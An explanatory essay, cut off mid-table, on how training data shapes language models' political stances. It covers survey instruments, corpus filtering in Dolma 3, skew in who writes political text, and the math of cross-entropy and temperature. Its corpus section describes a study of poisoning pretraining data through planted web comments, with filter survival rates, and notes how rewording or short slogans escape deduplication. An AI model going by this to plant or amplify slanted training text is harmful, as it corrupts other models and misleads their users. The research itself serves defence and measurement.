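# How training on human arguments shapes the stances of language models

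## What does it mean for a model to take a side, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text will continue. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, called its corpus, much of which comes from the web. The people who wrote that text disagree with one another about politics, science, history and values. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, and people now routinely ask them contested questions, so it matters what a model learns from that disagreement.

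A model asked "Should abortion be legal?" might describe the dispute, naming the main positions and the reasons people give for them. It might instead take the side of most writers in its corpus, or the side of the most prolific writers, who may be few. A hundred campaigners with two hundred posts each produce twice as many posts as ten thousand people who post once. The model might also state one side as settled, more firmly than the evidence allows. These outcomes can overlap. A model that treats the matter as settled may have got its side from the majority or from the campaigners, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

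A claim counts as disputed if sizeable groups of people publicly affirm it and others deny it, even if experts have settled the matter. A model has a stance on the claim if it tends to support or oppose it across many wordings of the question. An answer acknowledges the dispute if it presents the claim as contested and names the rival positions, and is one-sided if it presents one position as settled and omits the rivals. These definitions don't imply that a model believes anything. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) deliberately wrote of values "manifested in" models rather than values that models "have".

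### From corpus to chatbot

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At every position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to slightly raise the probability of the token that did come next. This reduces the negative log-likelihood, which Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, write as the sum of −log₂ P(token | the tokens before it) over all the tokens of a text. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 1/16 adds four, whether or not the text is true.

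A base model is a language model as it exists at the end of pretraining, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, but it may just as easily produce three more questions or the rest of a forum thread in which two people argue. Röttger and colleagues cite a warning by Murray Shanahan and co-authors against treating such a model as a single human-like persona, since it can play many characters. On that view, an opinion in a base model's output reflects whichever character it happens to be playing.

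In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on ratings of which answers people prefer. This also gives the model default ways of answering, including on political questions. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models, and the assistants built from them, politicians' social media posts with a neutral answer among the options. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% for base Gemma to 22.1% for its assistant version, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Testing only finished chatbots cannot separate this added caution from what the models learned from the corpus.

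Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable words when it writes. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, it answers yes in about 60 of 100 runs at temperature 1, about 69 at 0.5, and all 100 at 0, so a slight preference can look unanimous. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Libovický gave four small assistant models 143 items adapted from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and measured the squared distance between their answers and average human ones. On that scale, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from American opinion when Libovický sampled its answers, and 0.188 when the program always took the most probable word.

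### Four kinds of dispute

Whether a one-sided answer is a fault depends on what people are disagreeing about.

Some disputes are about values. People who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about whether abortion should be legal, and more evidence would not warrant a firm verdict for either side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers questions of this type, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", and separates them from factual ones such as "is climate change occurring?" In the study, 7,434 American participants rated AI answers on 20 issues. An answer with one short paragraph for each side won nearly equal approval from both, with an average gap below 5%, and lost less than 10% of approval compared with an answer that simply took the rater's side. Most users therefore do not seem to need a firm verdict on these questions. However,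 *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a near-universal consensus that models should not promote racism or domestic violence, and on such issues people want a consistent stance.

Other disputes concern facts that the evidence leaves open, such as whether demands for democracy set off the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2010. The question has an answer in principle, but people disagree about whether the main cause was political demands, unemployment, prices or corruption. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, of which five answered yes and four no. One can ask a model to be calibrated on such questions, so that how sure it is matches how often it is right. It may favor one answer, provided it also conveys how strong the evidence is.

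Experts have also settled some claims that large parts of the public still reject, such as that human activity is warming the climate. These claims warrant a firm answer, because an even-handed one would wrongly suggest that the evidence is evenly divided. Chalkidis (2026) argues more generally, in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, that presenting two poles as equally weighted is itself a choice with consequences.

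Finally, countries give rival accounts of who owns what and who did what first. Russian accounts tend to credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while Italian ones tend to credit Guglielmo Marconi. Japan and Russia both claim the southernmost Kuril Islands, and in tests by Alali and colleagues, seven models sided with Japan and two with Russia. When the researchers translated questions like this one into the languages of the two countries concerned, the models tended to support the country whose language the prompt was in. These disputes mix facts with judgements. A model can say firmly who administers an island or when an inventor filed a patent, but whose claim is justified depends on which treaties and principles one accepts, so an answer to that question should include the rival accounts.

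### Where a stance can show

Researchers can look for a model's stance in its next-word probabilities, its internal activations, or its written answers, and these methods can give different results.

A researcher using the probabilities records how much the model assigns to "for" and to "against" at the point where its vote should come. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) measures certainty by dividing the larger of the two by their sum: max(P₊, P₋) / (P₊ + P₋). By that measure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini scored close to the maximum of 1 on most votes. However, the formula leaves out the probability assigned to all other words. A model that assigns 0.03 to "for" and 0.01 to "against" scores 0.75, although 96% of its probability went to other words, perhaps ones that would have opened a refusal or a balanced reply.

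Activations are the numbers that pass through a model's layers while it processes a prompt. Researchers can test what information these numbers carry by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to them. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), probes on Llama 3.1 8B recovered political leaning with up to 90% accuracy from a single attention head, one of the many small components that carry information between words. When the researchers pushed the 256 most responsive heads, a quarter of the total, in a chosen political direction, the model's questionnaire answers shifted the same way, so the information evidently plays some part in producing answers. But a successful probe doesn't establish that a model has a stance, because even a model with no lean has to tell left-wing from right-wing text in order to predict either.

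Users see the answer a model writes. Researchers used to rank the probabilities of the answer options instead because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, base models follow instructions so poorly that their completions are hard to interpret. Researchers then applied the same method to chatbots, where it misleads. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 opinion-survey questions, ten times each with the options in shuffled order. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option in the model's written answer. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain part of the gap, since a model can give "C" more probability than the other letters and still write that it has no opinion. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may show a smaller gap, but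 chatbots still decline to answer and open with pleasantries.

Comparing a model's answers with its activations is cleaner when both are measured at the same token of the same prompt, because a difference between them then cannot come from wording. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which studies human motives rather than politics, makes this comparison using the probabilities of the answer digits 1 to 6.

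### The instruments

Most early studies gave models questionnaires meant for people. A typical one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. Röttger and colleagues used it as a case study of what can go wrong with such questionnaires. Of the 12 studies they found that had given the test to language models, ten had told the model to pick one of the four answers. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tried never gave a usable answer, and no model gave one more than 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 set out arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore rules out answers that acknowledge the dispute.

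Researchers usually address a model's sensitivity to phrasing by asking the same question in different words. The same team wrote ten versions of the opening question, as close in meaning as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view", and left the rest of the prompt alone. For 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under some versions and disagreed under others. A Mistral model did the same for 14. Changing the version could move either model's overall score by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Larger samples help, and one research design gathers 2,160 answers per statement. But averaging unstable answers can make a model look moderate when it has no steady stance, and the instability may itself reflect disagreement in the training text.

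Open-ended writing tasks are closer to what people use chatbots for. Röttger and colleagues asked for blog posts and opinion pieces on the same propositions, still requiring a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition, which suggests that a tendency to pick "agree" on questionnaires explains much of the difference.

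The much larger *IssueBench* combines 212 political issues, each framed neutrally, positively and negatively, with 3,916 request templates from real conversations, which makes 2.49 million prompts. Another model rates each reply on a five-point scale from purely favourable to purely critical. With neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini's replies got the same rating at least half of the time on 180 of the 212 issues. That rating was neutral or ambivalent for 69 of those issues and leaned one way for the other 111. A drawback of free-text replies is that a person or a model has to score them. The scoring model here seldom confused favourable replies with critical ones, but it had more trouble telling "only" favourable or critical from "mostly".

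Researchers can test a base model without needing an answer from it, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to different texts. Lerner and Yvon measure perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts by far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts by social democrats. Under the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Portuguese manifesto passages of matched length averaged 128 bits for the Socialist Party and 152 for the far-right party Chega.

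A party's text may have high perplexity because its style or subjects are unusual, so a high number does not show that the model opposes the party. The method also gives a very different picture of post-training. The perplexities of base models and their assistant versions correlate at 0.99, whereas Osman and colleagues saw neutral answers become much more common. Both results can hold, because the first measures how well a model predicts a party's prose and the second measures what it writes when asked for a verdict.

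### When the instrument changes the result

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether a questionnaire predicts how a model votes on an actual law. The questionnaire, Smartvote, matches Swiss voters to candidates. Barmettler put 67 of its policy questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. Nine leading models also received the official summaries of 48 national referenda from 2021 to 2026 and had to vote yes or no. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the time in the main condition, leaving eight. For each of these, Barmettler correlated the left-to-right order of the six main parties with the model's agreement with each party.

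On Smartvote, the models agreed less with parties further to the right (average correlation −0.77). On the referenda, they tended to agree more with those parties (+0.34), and the best match for five of the eight models moved from a left-wing party to the centrist Die Mitte. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its direction on the referenda (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). Some models' answers also varied with the language. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian, while GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9% of the proposals.

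Part of the reversal may have little to do with left and right. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. Swiss left-wing parties disproportionately back change, so a model that tends to vote no moves away from them without any shift in ideology. Each correlation also rests on only six parties, none of the eight referendum correlations is significant by itself, and the two instruments differ in their questions and answer scales. The study gives good reason to doubt that a Smartvote score predicts votes, but it doesn't show which of these differences explains the reversal.

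Chalkidis compares two sets of prompts that differ only in how they were written, keeping the topics, models and judges the same. One set follows the template method, inserting a ready-made phrase into a frame such as "What is your opinion on X?" Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the prompts in the other set from start to finish, using real users' messages as examples. Each set has 2,700 prompts on six topics, divided among requests for information, opinions and writing help, and among neutral and partisan users. Three judge models scored each reply from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral.

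GPT 5.4 mini's replies to neutral prompts averaged 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts came from templates and 0.07 points when a model wrote them. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the difference.

| Neutral prompts on | Task | Lean with templates | Lean with model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (toward urgent action) | Information | 1.63 | 0.39 |
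| | Opinion | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| | Writing | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine (toward Ukraine) | Information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| | Opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| | Writing | 1.36 | 0.02 |

The problem seems to come from the slot for the topic phrase, which has to be grammatical in every template. The neutral phrase for climate was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. It also combines a scientific finding with a policy choice, so a lean of 1.63 could reflect firmness about either. Human raters judged the model-written prompts almost as likely as genuine ones to come from a real person, and the templates clearly less likely.

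This does not invalidate every template study. Chalkidis wrote the slot phrases for the comparison, whereas the neutral versions in *IssueBench* include bare names such as "capitalism", which presuppose less. A prompt that a model wrote to sound even-handed may also elicit an even-handed reply, so neither set of prompts provides a truly neutral baseline.

Presenting the same text in a different format can change the measured stance. Osman and colleagues gave one Gemma model 2,000 posts by politicians as multiple-choice questions in five wordings, as posts to reply to, and as posts to quote with a comment. For 1,460 posts, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. Both the reply and the comment matched that majority answer for only 714 of these, about 36% of the original 2,000. Two annotators examined 30 mismatches and found three errors by the judge model and 22 replies or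 comments that agreed or disagreed only weakly with the post. Some apparent contradictions are therefore the same view stated firmly in one format and hedged in another.

### What a trustworthy measurement needs

A sound test has to let a model avoid choosing a side, and should record balanced answers separately from refusals and evasions. Chalkidis notes that an average score of zero can come from even-handed replies or from one-sided replies that cancel out. Researchers also need to sort the claims by kind beforehand. Otherwise, a firm answer about climate warming would count as bias, just like a firm answer about abortion.

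The prompts should resemble what people type and come in many wordings, with repeated samples of each; Libovický recommends dozens. Human readers should check the scoring model's judgments. Chalkidis compared the three judges only with one another, which shows that they agree but not whether people would agree with them. Where possible, the same claims should be tested with more than one instrument, because a stance that appears in a questionnaire but not in an essay is an effect of the questionnaire format. Where that isn't possible, Röttger and colleagues advise making "local rather than global claims", that is, reporting only what a model did in a particular setting.

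To find out what a model learned from human arguments, researchers need access to the base model as well as the chatbot, and they need to know what the corpus contained. Unless they know who wrote what, and how much, they can't tell whether a model is following the majority or a hundred prolific campaigners.

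## How much argument is in the training data, and who wrote it?

Most AI companies keep their corpora secret, so outsiders learn about training text mainly from open models. One of these is Olmo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI published both the corpus, Dolma 3, and the programs that built it. According to the report, *Olmo 3* (2025), web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens and academic PDFs another 13.6%. The web pages include ordinary people's arguments in blog posts, forum threads and comments under articles.

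### From web page to corpus

A model can learn from an argument about abortion in the comments under a news article only if a crawler has saved the comments. Dolma 3, a training dataset, starts from 252.6 billion documents that Common Crawl had gathered by the end of 2024. Common Crawl is a foundation that copies much of the web and gives the copies away. Its crawler stores the code that a server sends but does not run scripts, so it misses any comment that a script loads later. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that comments are generally in the code already. Site owners can also block crawlers, which keeps out every argument on the site.

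Next, a program extracts the text and discards menus and layout. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, put the same pages through three such programs and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39% survived in more than one. Dolma 3 uses Resiliparse, which applies simple rules to the page's code. RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, uses Trafilatura, whose design favours keeping comments, lists and tables. Another large corpus, Nemotron-CC, uses jusText, which judges each block of text by features such as length and link density. Of the three, jusText is probably the most likely to drop a one-line reply, though Li and colleagues did not count comments separately.

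Rule-based filters then discard pages from blocked sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language filter removes pages that aren't in English. Together these steps cut Dolma 3's web pages to 38.8 billion. None of the rules concerns opinions, but the language filter affects which side of a dispute is well represented, so Olmo 3 learned about the Kuril Islands mostly from people writing in English.

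Deduplication shrinks the collection again, to 9.7 billion pages, and affects how much weight prolific campaigners get relative to majorities. The developers removed copies and near-copies of whole pages, then repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 to 100 English words, keeping at least one occurrence of each. A news agency's story on 300 websites may therefore shrink to a single page, but if 300 people make the same point in their own words, all 300 versions remain. Campaigners gain little by pasting one long message in many places, but they can avoid deduplication by rewording the message or repeating a short slogan.

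The last step is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. Olmo 3's developers trained theirs to distinguish ordinary web pages from text they wanted more of, namely chatbot conversations and answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times in the final mix.

### How many comments get through

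Graf and colleagues tested whether propagandists could plant text in training data by commenting on websites. Planted text did shift preferences in small base models that they trained. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on live websites, they replaced the comments in saved copies with their own text and ran the copies through Dolma 3's pipeline. The text extractor, Resiliparse, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the resulting pages, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those still left passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all the filters. The rate was slightly higher, at 7.2%, for pages with their original comments.

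For natural comments, multiplying the three rates gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072 ≈ 0.0018,

so about 0.18% of crawled pages reach the corpus with comments on them. Wikipedia, which developers often single out as a valuable source, makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3's pool.

The comparison probably understates how common comments are, because the two percentages have different bases. The 0.18% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which the filters remove whether or not they have comments, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after most of the filtering. Olmo 3's rule-based and language filters removed 84.6% of all web documents, and the same two steps removed about 88% of the pages with planted comments. If the filters remove pages with comments only slightly more often than the average page, pages with surviving comments should make up closer to 2% of what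 remains. This estimate is rough because the two loss rates come from different crawls. It also counts pages rather than words, so a long article with one line of comment still counts.

Dedicated forums are a bigger gap in the count. Graf and colleagues looked for the traces that known comment platforms leave in a page's code. In a larger tally of 372,883 pages with comments, they found the blogging software WordPress on 85.2%, but the forum programs phpBB and vBulletin on only 0.4% and 0.3%. Their list of platforms doesn't include Reddit. The count may therefore miss many of the places where people argue at greatest length. About 23% of the pages in the same tally let people comment without an account.

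Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 300 pages in the style of Wikipedia. Each page contained a planted claim that one company was better than its rival. The claim remained on 65.3% of the pages, but only 34.3% kept both the claim and its question-and-answer form. Rewriting of this kind can preserve an opinion while removing the signs that it was written as a reply to someone.

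### What quality filters favour

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format. Llama 3.1 405B labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model learned to imitate it, matching over 90% of the labels that Llama had assigned with confidence. Comment sections and discussion forums, which the researchers merged because models had trouble telling them apart, made up 8.3% of the text. Politics, a topic that includes campaigns, legislation, activism and social issues, made up 7.9%. The two shares overlap, since people discuss politics in comments, and neither covers everything that people dispute. Health, for example, made up 6.5% of the text and religion 4.8%.

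This corpus had already passed rule-based filters and deduplication. Wettig and colleagues then applied two widely used quality filters, each keeping roughly the top-scoring 15% of the text. The FineWeb-Edu filter approximates a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. The DCLM filter scores text by how closely it resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

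| Share of the text | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (topic) | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Editorials, essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

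Given how much each filter discards, FineWeb-Edu kept about 8% of the text from comment sections and forums, and DCLM about 22%. Two developers could start from the same crawl, both filter for "quality", and end up with very different amounts of public argument. Both filters raised the share of editorials and essays and lowered that of news reports, so professional opinion writing gained ground on reporting. (The nonfiction category also includes memoirs and obituaries, so not all of the gain is opinion.)

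Olmo 3's quality classifier resembles DCLM's, and its developers trained it on much the same examples, so it probably favours discussion threads too. It should not raise the share of politics in the same way, because the developers ranked pages only against others on the same topic. They set the balance between topics separately, by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would score best on a set of benchmarks. The mixture they chose contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. The amount of politics in Olmo 3's training data therefore depended partly on what improves a model's test scores in other subjects.

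### Which way the political pages lean

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many training documents take a political side, then compares the corpora with the models' stances. The latest version of the study covers the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose corpora don't overlap. The researchers drew random samples, leaving out code and mathematics, and labelled each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

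| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
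| Olmo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of pretraining documents lean politically left or right, compared with about 2.5% of post-training documents. Dolma 3's final mix has 3.15 billion web pages, so if 6% of them lean politically, that makes about 190 million. The political content in the post-training data is more lopsided than in the pretraining data. Among 144,927 example answers, the classifier found 3,289 that leaned left and 523 that leaned right.

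The classifier consists of two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Each labels a document "left", "right" or "neutral" based on its vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax", for instance), the positions it supports, and what it emphasises or leaves out. If one label is "neutral" and the other is "left" or "right", the classifier uses the partisan label. If one is "left" and the other "right", it uses Gemma's label.

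Ceron and colleagues tested this classifier on 2,923 American news articles that human experts had rated. It correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of web documents from Dolma, it identified 81% of the 81 left-leaning documents and 89% of the 64 right-leaning ones. The classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text, so the true left-to-right ratios are probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

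False alarms are harder to assess. In the news test, the classifier gave a partisan label to 14% of the neutral articles. Its error rate can't have been that high across the corpora, where it labelled only 5.4% of documents partisan. But since nearly all web pages are neutral, even an error rate of 1% would account for almost a fifth of that 5.4%. The test on web documents included no neutral pages, so it can't measure this error rate. The leftward lean is a firmer result than the 5.4% figure, which is best read as a rough estimate.

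The researchers separately checked where pages came from by matching 94 of the most-visited American news outlets to the web addresses in three of the corpora. They classed each outlet as left- or right-leaning by which way more of its expert-rated articles leaned. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of the matched pages in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3.

This supports the direction of the imbalance but is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 94 outlets, 74 counted as left-leaning, so the left's share would have been 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of pages. The researchers also restricted the check to pages that their classifier had labelled left or right, so the two estimates aren't fully independent. Perhaps more usefully, the check shows that these outlets' pages make up only 1.29% of Dolma 3 and at most about a fifth of its leaning documents.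 The rest of those documents must come from smaller publications, organisations, blogs, forums and other sources.

A ratio of 2 to 1 compares the two sides only with each other, not with the evidence or public opinion. Its categories also come from American party politics, so a page that calls for cutting emissions counts as left-leaning even if it reports the science accurately. The overall ratio doesn't apply to every dispute. When Ceron and colleagues grouped the documents by subject, they found that both sides wrote about the federal government, climate protection and relations with China, but left-leaning pages focused on minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy, while right-leaning pages focused on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. On some questions, a model may therefore be trained on one side's case far more often than the overall ratio suggests, and on others the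 balance may be reversed.

### Who writes the political posts

A small minority writes most of the political text on social media, so even a perfect count of pages would not show how many people hold each view. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* used a random sample of American adults with public accounts and, as infoDOCKET's *Data Analysis* (2019) explains, followed their tweets from June 2018 to June 2019. The most prolific political users, 6% of the total, wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics, Courthouse News reported. Per person, they wrote more than 40 times as many of these tweets as everyone else. In a later Pew study, from May 2020 to May 2021, people aged 50 and over were 24% of American adults on Twitter but wrote 78% of the political tweets, according to The Media Leader.

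Reddit shows a similar pattern and is closer to the training data, since it is one of Falcon 2's training sources. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) draws on 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users of r/politics, the site's largest political forum, from June 2021 to March 2023. By its measure, 59.4% of the users were politically neutral but wrote only 17.9% of the comments. Users with a political lean wrote nearly seven times as many comments on average as neutral ones.

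The researchers scored each comment by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress had used more often in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. They classed an author as neutral if the scores of that person's comments from the second half of 2021 averaged zero. Someone who posted only two short comments may never have used any of the phrases, so some of the "neutral" authors probably had firm views but wrote little. The data clearly show that a minority wrote most of the comments, but they are weaker evidence that the quieter majority was moderate.

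Comments on news sites, the kind that Graf and colleagues traced into the corpus, also come mostly from a few people. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) compared participation across types of news and found it most unequal under political stories. The more popular an article was, the more a small group of frequent commenters dominated its comments. None of these participation studies tracked whether its writers' text ended up in a corpus, so nobody knows how much of the inequality survives filtering. But no step in producing Dolma 3 limits how much a single author can contribute, and deduplication only removes near-verbatim repeats.

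*Personal Narratives Empower Politically Disinclined Individuals to Engage in Political Discussions* (2025) cites a Pew survey in which 70% of Americans said they rarely or never post about politics on social media. The people who stay quiet are not a random sample of the public. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues in private Reddit communities for four weeks. People who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were the most likely to post nothing, but among those who did post, people with this opinion tended to post more.

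*Personal Narratives Empower Politically Disinclined Individuals to Engage in Political Discussions* found that on political subreddits, users who seldom took part were more likely to draw on personal stories than the most active users. A corpus that over-represents the most active users will therefore contain less argument from personal stories than one in which everyone wrote the same amount.

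## What does next-word prediction do with text that contradicts itself?

Suppose that 100 documents about one disputed claim remain after filtering. Sixty assert position A, 25 assert the opposite position, B, and 15 say that the matter is disputed. For simplicity, suppose also that all 100 begin with the same words and that the next token shows which of the three kinds a document is. After those words, an ideal model, trained on this text until it can improve no further, gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.25 and "disputed" 0.15. These probabilities are the same whether the 60 documents come from 60 people or from one, and whether A is true or false.

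### Why training matches the frequencies

The quantity that pretraining minimises, called cross-entropy, is the average number of bits per token. If the model gives the three continuations the probabilities q_A, q_B and q_D, the loss in the example is

L = −(0.60 log₂ q_A + 0.25 log₂ q_B + 0.15 log₂ q_D).

A model that matches the shares in the text has a loss of 1.35 bits. One that gives A a probability of 0.90 and each of the other two continuations 0.05 has a loss of 1.82 bits, because it assigns so little probability to the continuations in the 40 documents that do not assert A. One that gives each continuation a probability of one third has a loss of 1.58 bits. A model that always predicted "disputed" would have an infinite loss, since it would assign zero probability to the continuations in the other 85 documents.

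Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, set out the short proof that no other probabilities do better. If p stands for the frequencies in the text and q for the model's probabilities, then

L = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy, H(p), measures how varied the text is and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over the continuations. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. For the firm model above, the divergence is 0.47 bits.

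That model would not stay firm. Giving a continuation slightly more probability lowers the loss at a rate proportional to p/q, where p is the continuation's share in the text and q is its current probability. The ratio is 5 for B and only 0.67 for A, so moving probability from A to B lowers the loss. Moving probability stops helping when all the ratios are equal, which happens only when q equals p for every continuation.

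The result holds separately for each context, meaning the text before the token. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves it for a finite collection of text, where the best prediction gives each token a probability equal to the proportion of times it followed that context. Even a reasonable position gets a probability of zero if no writer expressed it in that context.

Real models only approach this ideal. Saunshi and colleagues point to imperfect optimisation, limited data and limits on what a model can represent. Few long passages occur twice, so a model also has to treat similar contexts as the same, and the formula does not define which contexts count as similar.

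A small experiment nevertheless had a similar result. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued the pretraining of four models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the text contained two biographies that differed only in the person's university or employer. They then had the models complete sentences about these people and compared them with copies trained on only one biography per person. The copies settled on a single answer, while the models trained on contradictory biographies put some of their probability on competing answers.

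The conflict appeared late in the network. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty about the next word fell through the middle layers in both versions. They diverged only in the last few layers, where uncertainty rose again in the version with contradictory training. The other three models showed the same pattern. The researchers found no component that resolves conflicts in general and suggest that separate circuits may store the rival facts.

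### A split model need not mention the split

A model that gives B a probability of 0.25 may still write an answer that never mentions B, because the program has to pick one continuation and the following words build on that choice. Of 100 users who each ask once at temperature 1, about 60 get an answer that asserts A and about 25 get one that asserts B. Only the other 15 learn that there is a dispute. Someone could discover the split by asking many times and counting the answers, but each answer may be worded as firmly as the documents it resembles.

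How often the model's output mentions the dispute depends on how many documents mention it, not on how evenly the other documents are divided. If 50 documents asserted A, 50 asserted B and none mentioned the opposing view, an ideal model's output would assert A half the time and B half the time, and would never mention the disagreement.

Lowering the temperature widens the gap between the model's probabilities and what users see. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 become about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05 after rescaling. A temperature of 0.2 raises the original probabilities to the fifth power, so they become about 0.987, 0.012 and 0.001.

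Developers often use low temperatures because they make text less erratic. On a disputed question, low temperatures also eliminate the least common kind of answer first. In this example, answers that acknowledge the dispute fall from 15 in 100 to one in 1,000, and the minority position, B, soon disappears too. If more writers had acknowledged the dispute than supported B, B would have disappeared first. If writers who acknowledged the dispute had been the largest group, nearly every answer at a low temperature would have done the same.

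However, sampling works on tokens, and people can express the same position in many ways. Suppose the 60 documents for A open in three different ways, 20 documents each, while all 25 documents for B open with the same slogan. The slogan is the most probable continuation, at 0.25 against 0.20 for each opening of A, so at temperature 0 the model would always produce the minority position. Campaigners who all use the same phrase could therefore gain more influence than their numbers alone would give them. Deduplication does little to prevent this because it leaves short slogans in place.

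### How a prompt selects a camp

So far, all 100 documents have shared one context. Suppose instead that half come from one kind of site and half from another, with different readers. On the first kind, 45 of the 50 documents assert A, 2 assert B and 3 mention the dispute. On the second, 15 assert A, 23 assert B and 12 mention the dispute. The totals are still 60, 25 and 15, but the best prediction now depends on the kind of site.

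| What the prompt resembles | Temperature 1 (A / B / disputed) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind of site equally | 0.60 / 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.81 / 0.14 / 0.05 | 0.987 / 0.012 / 0.001 |
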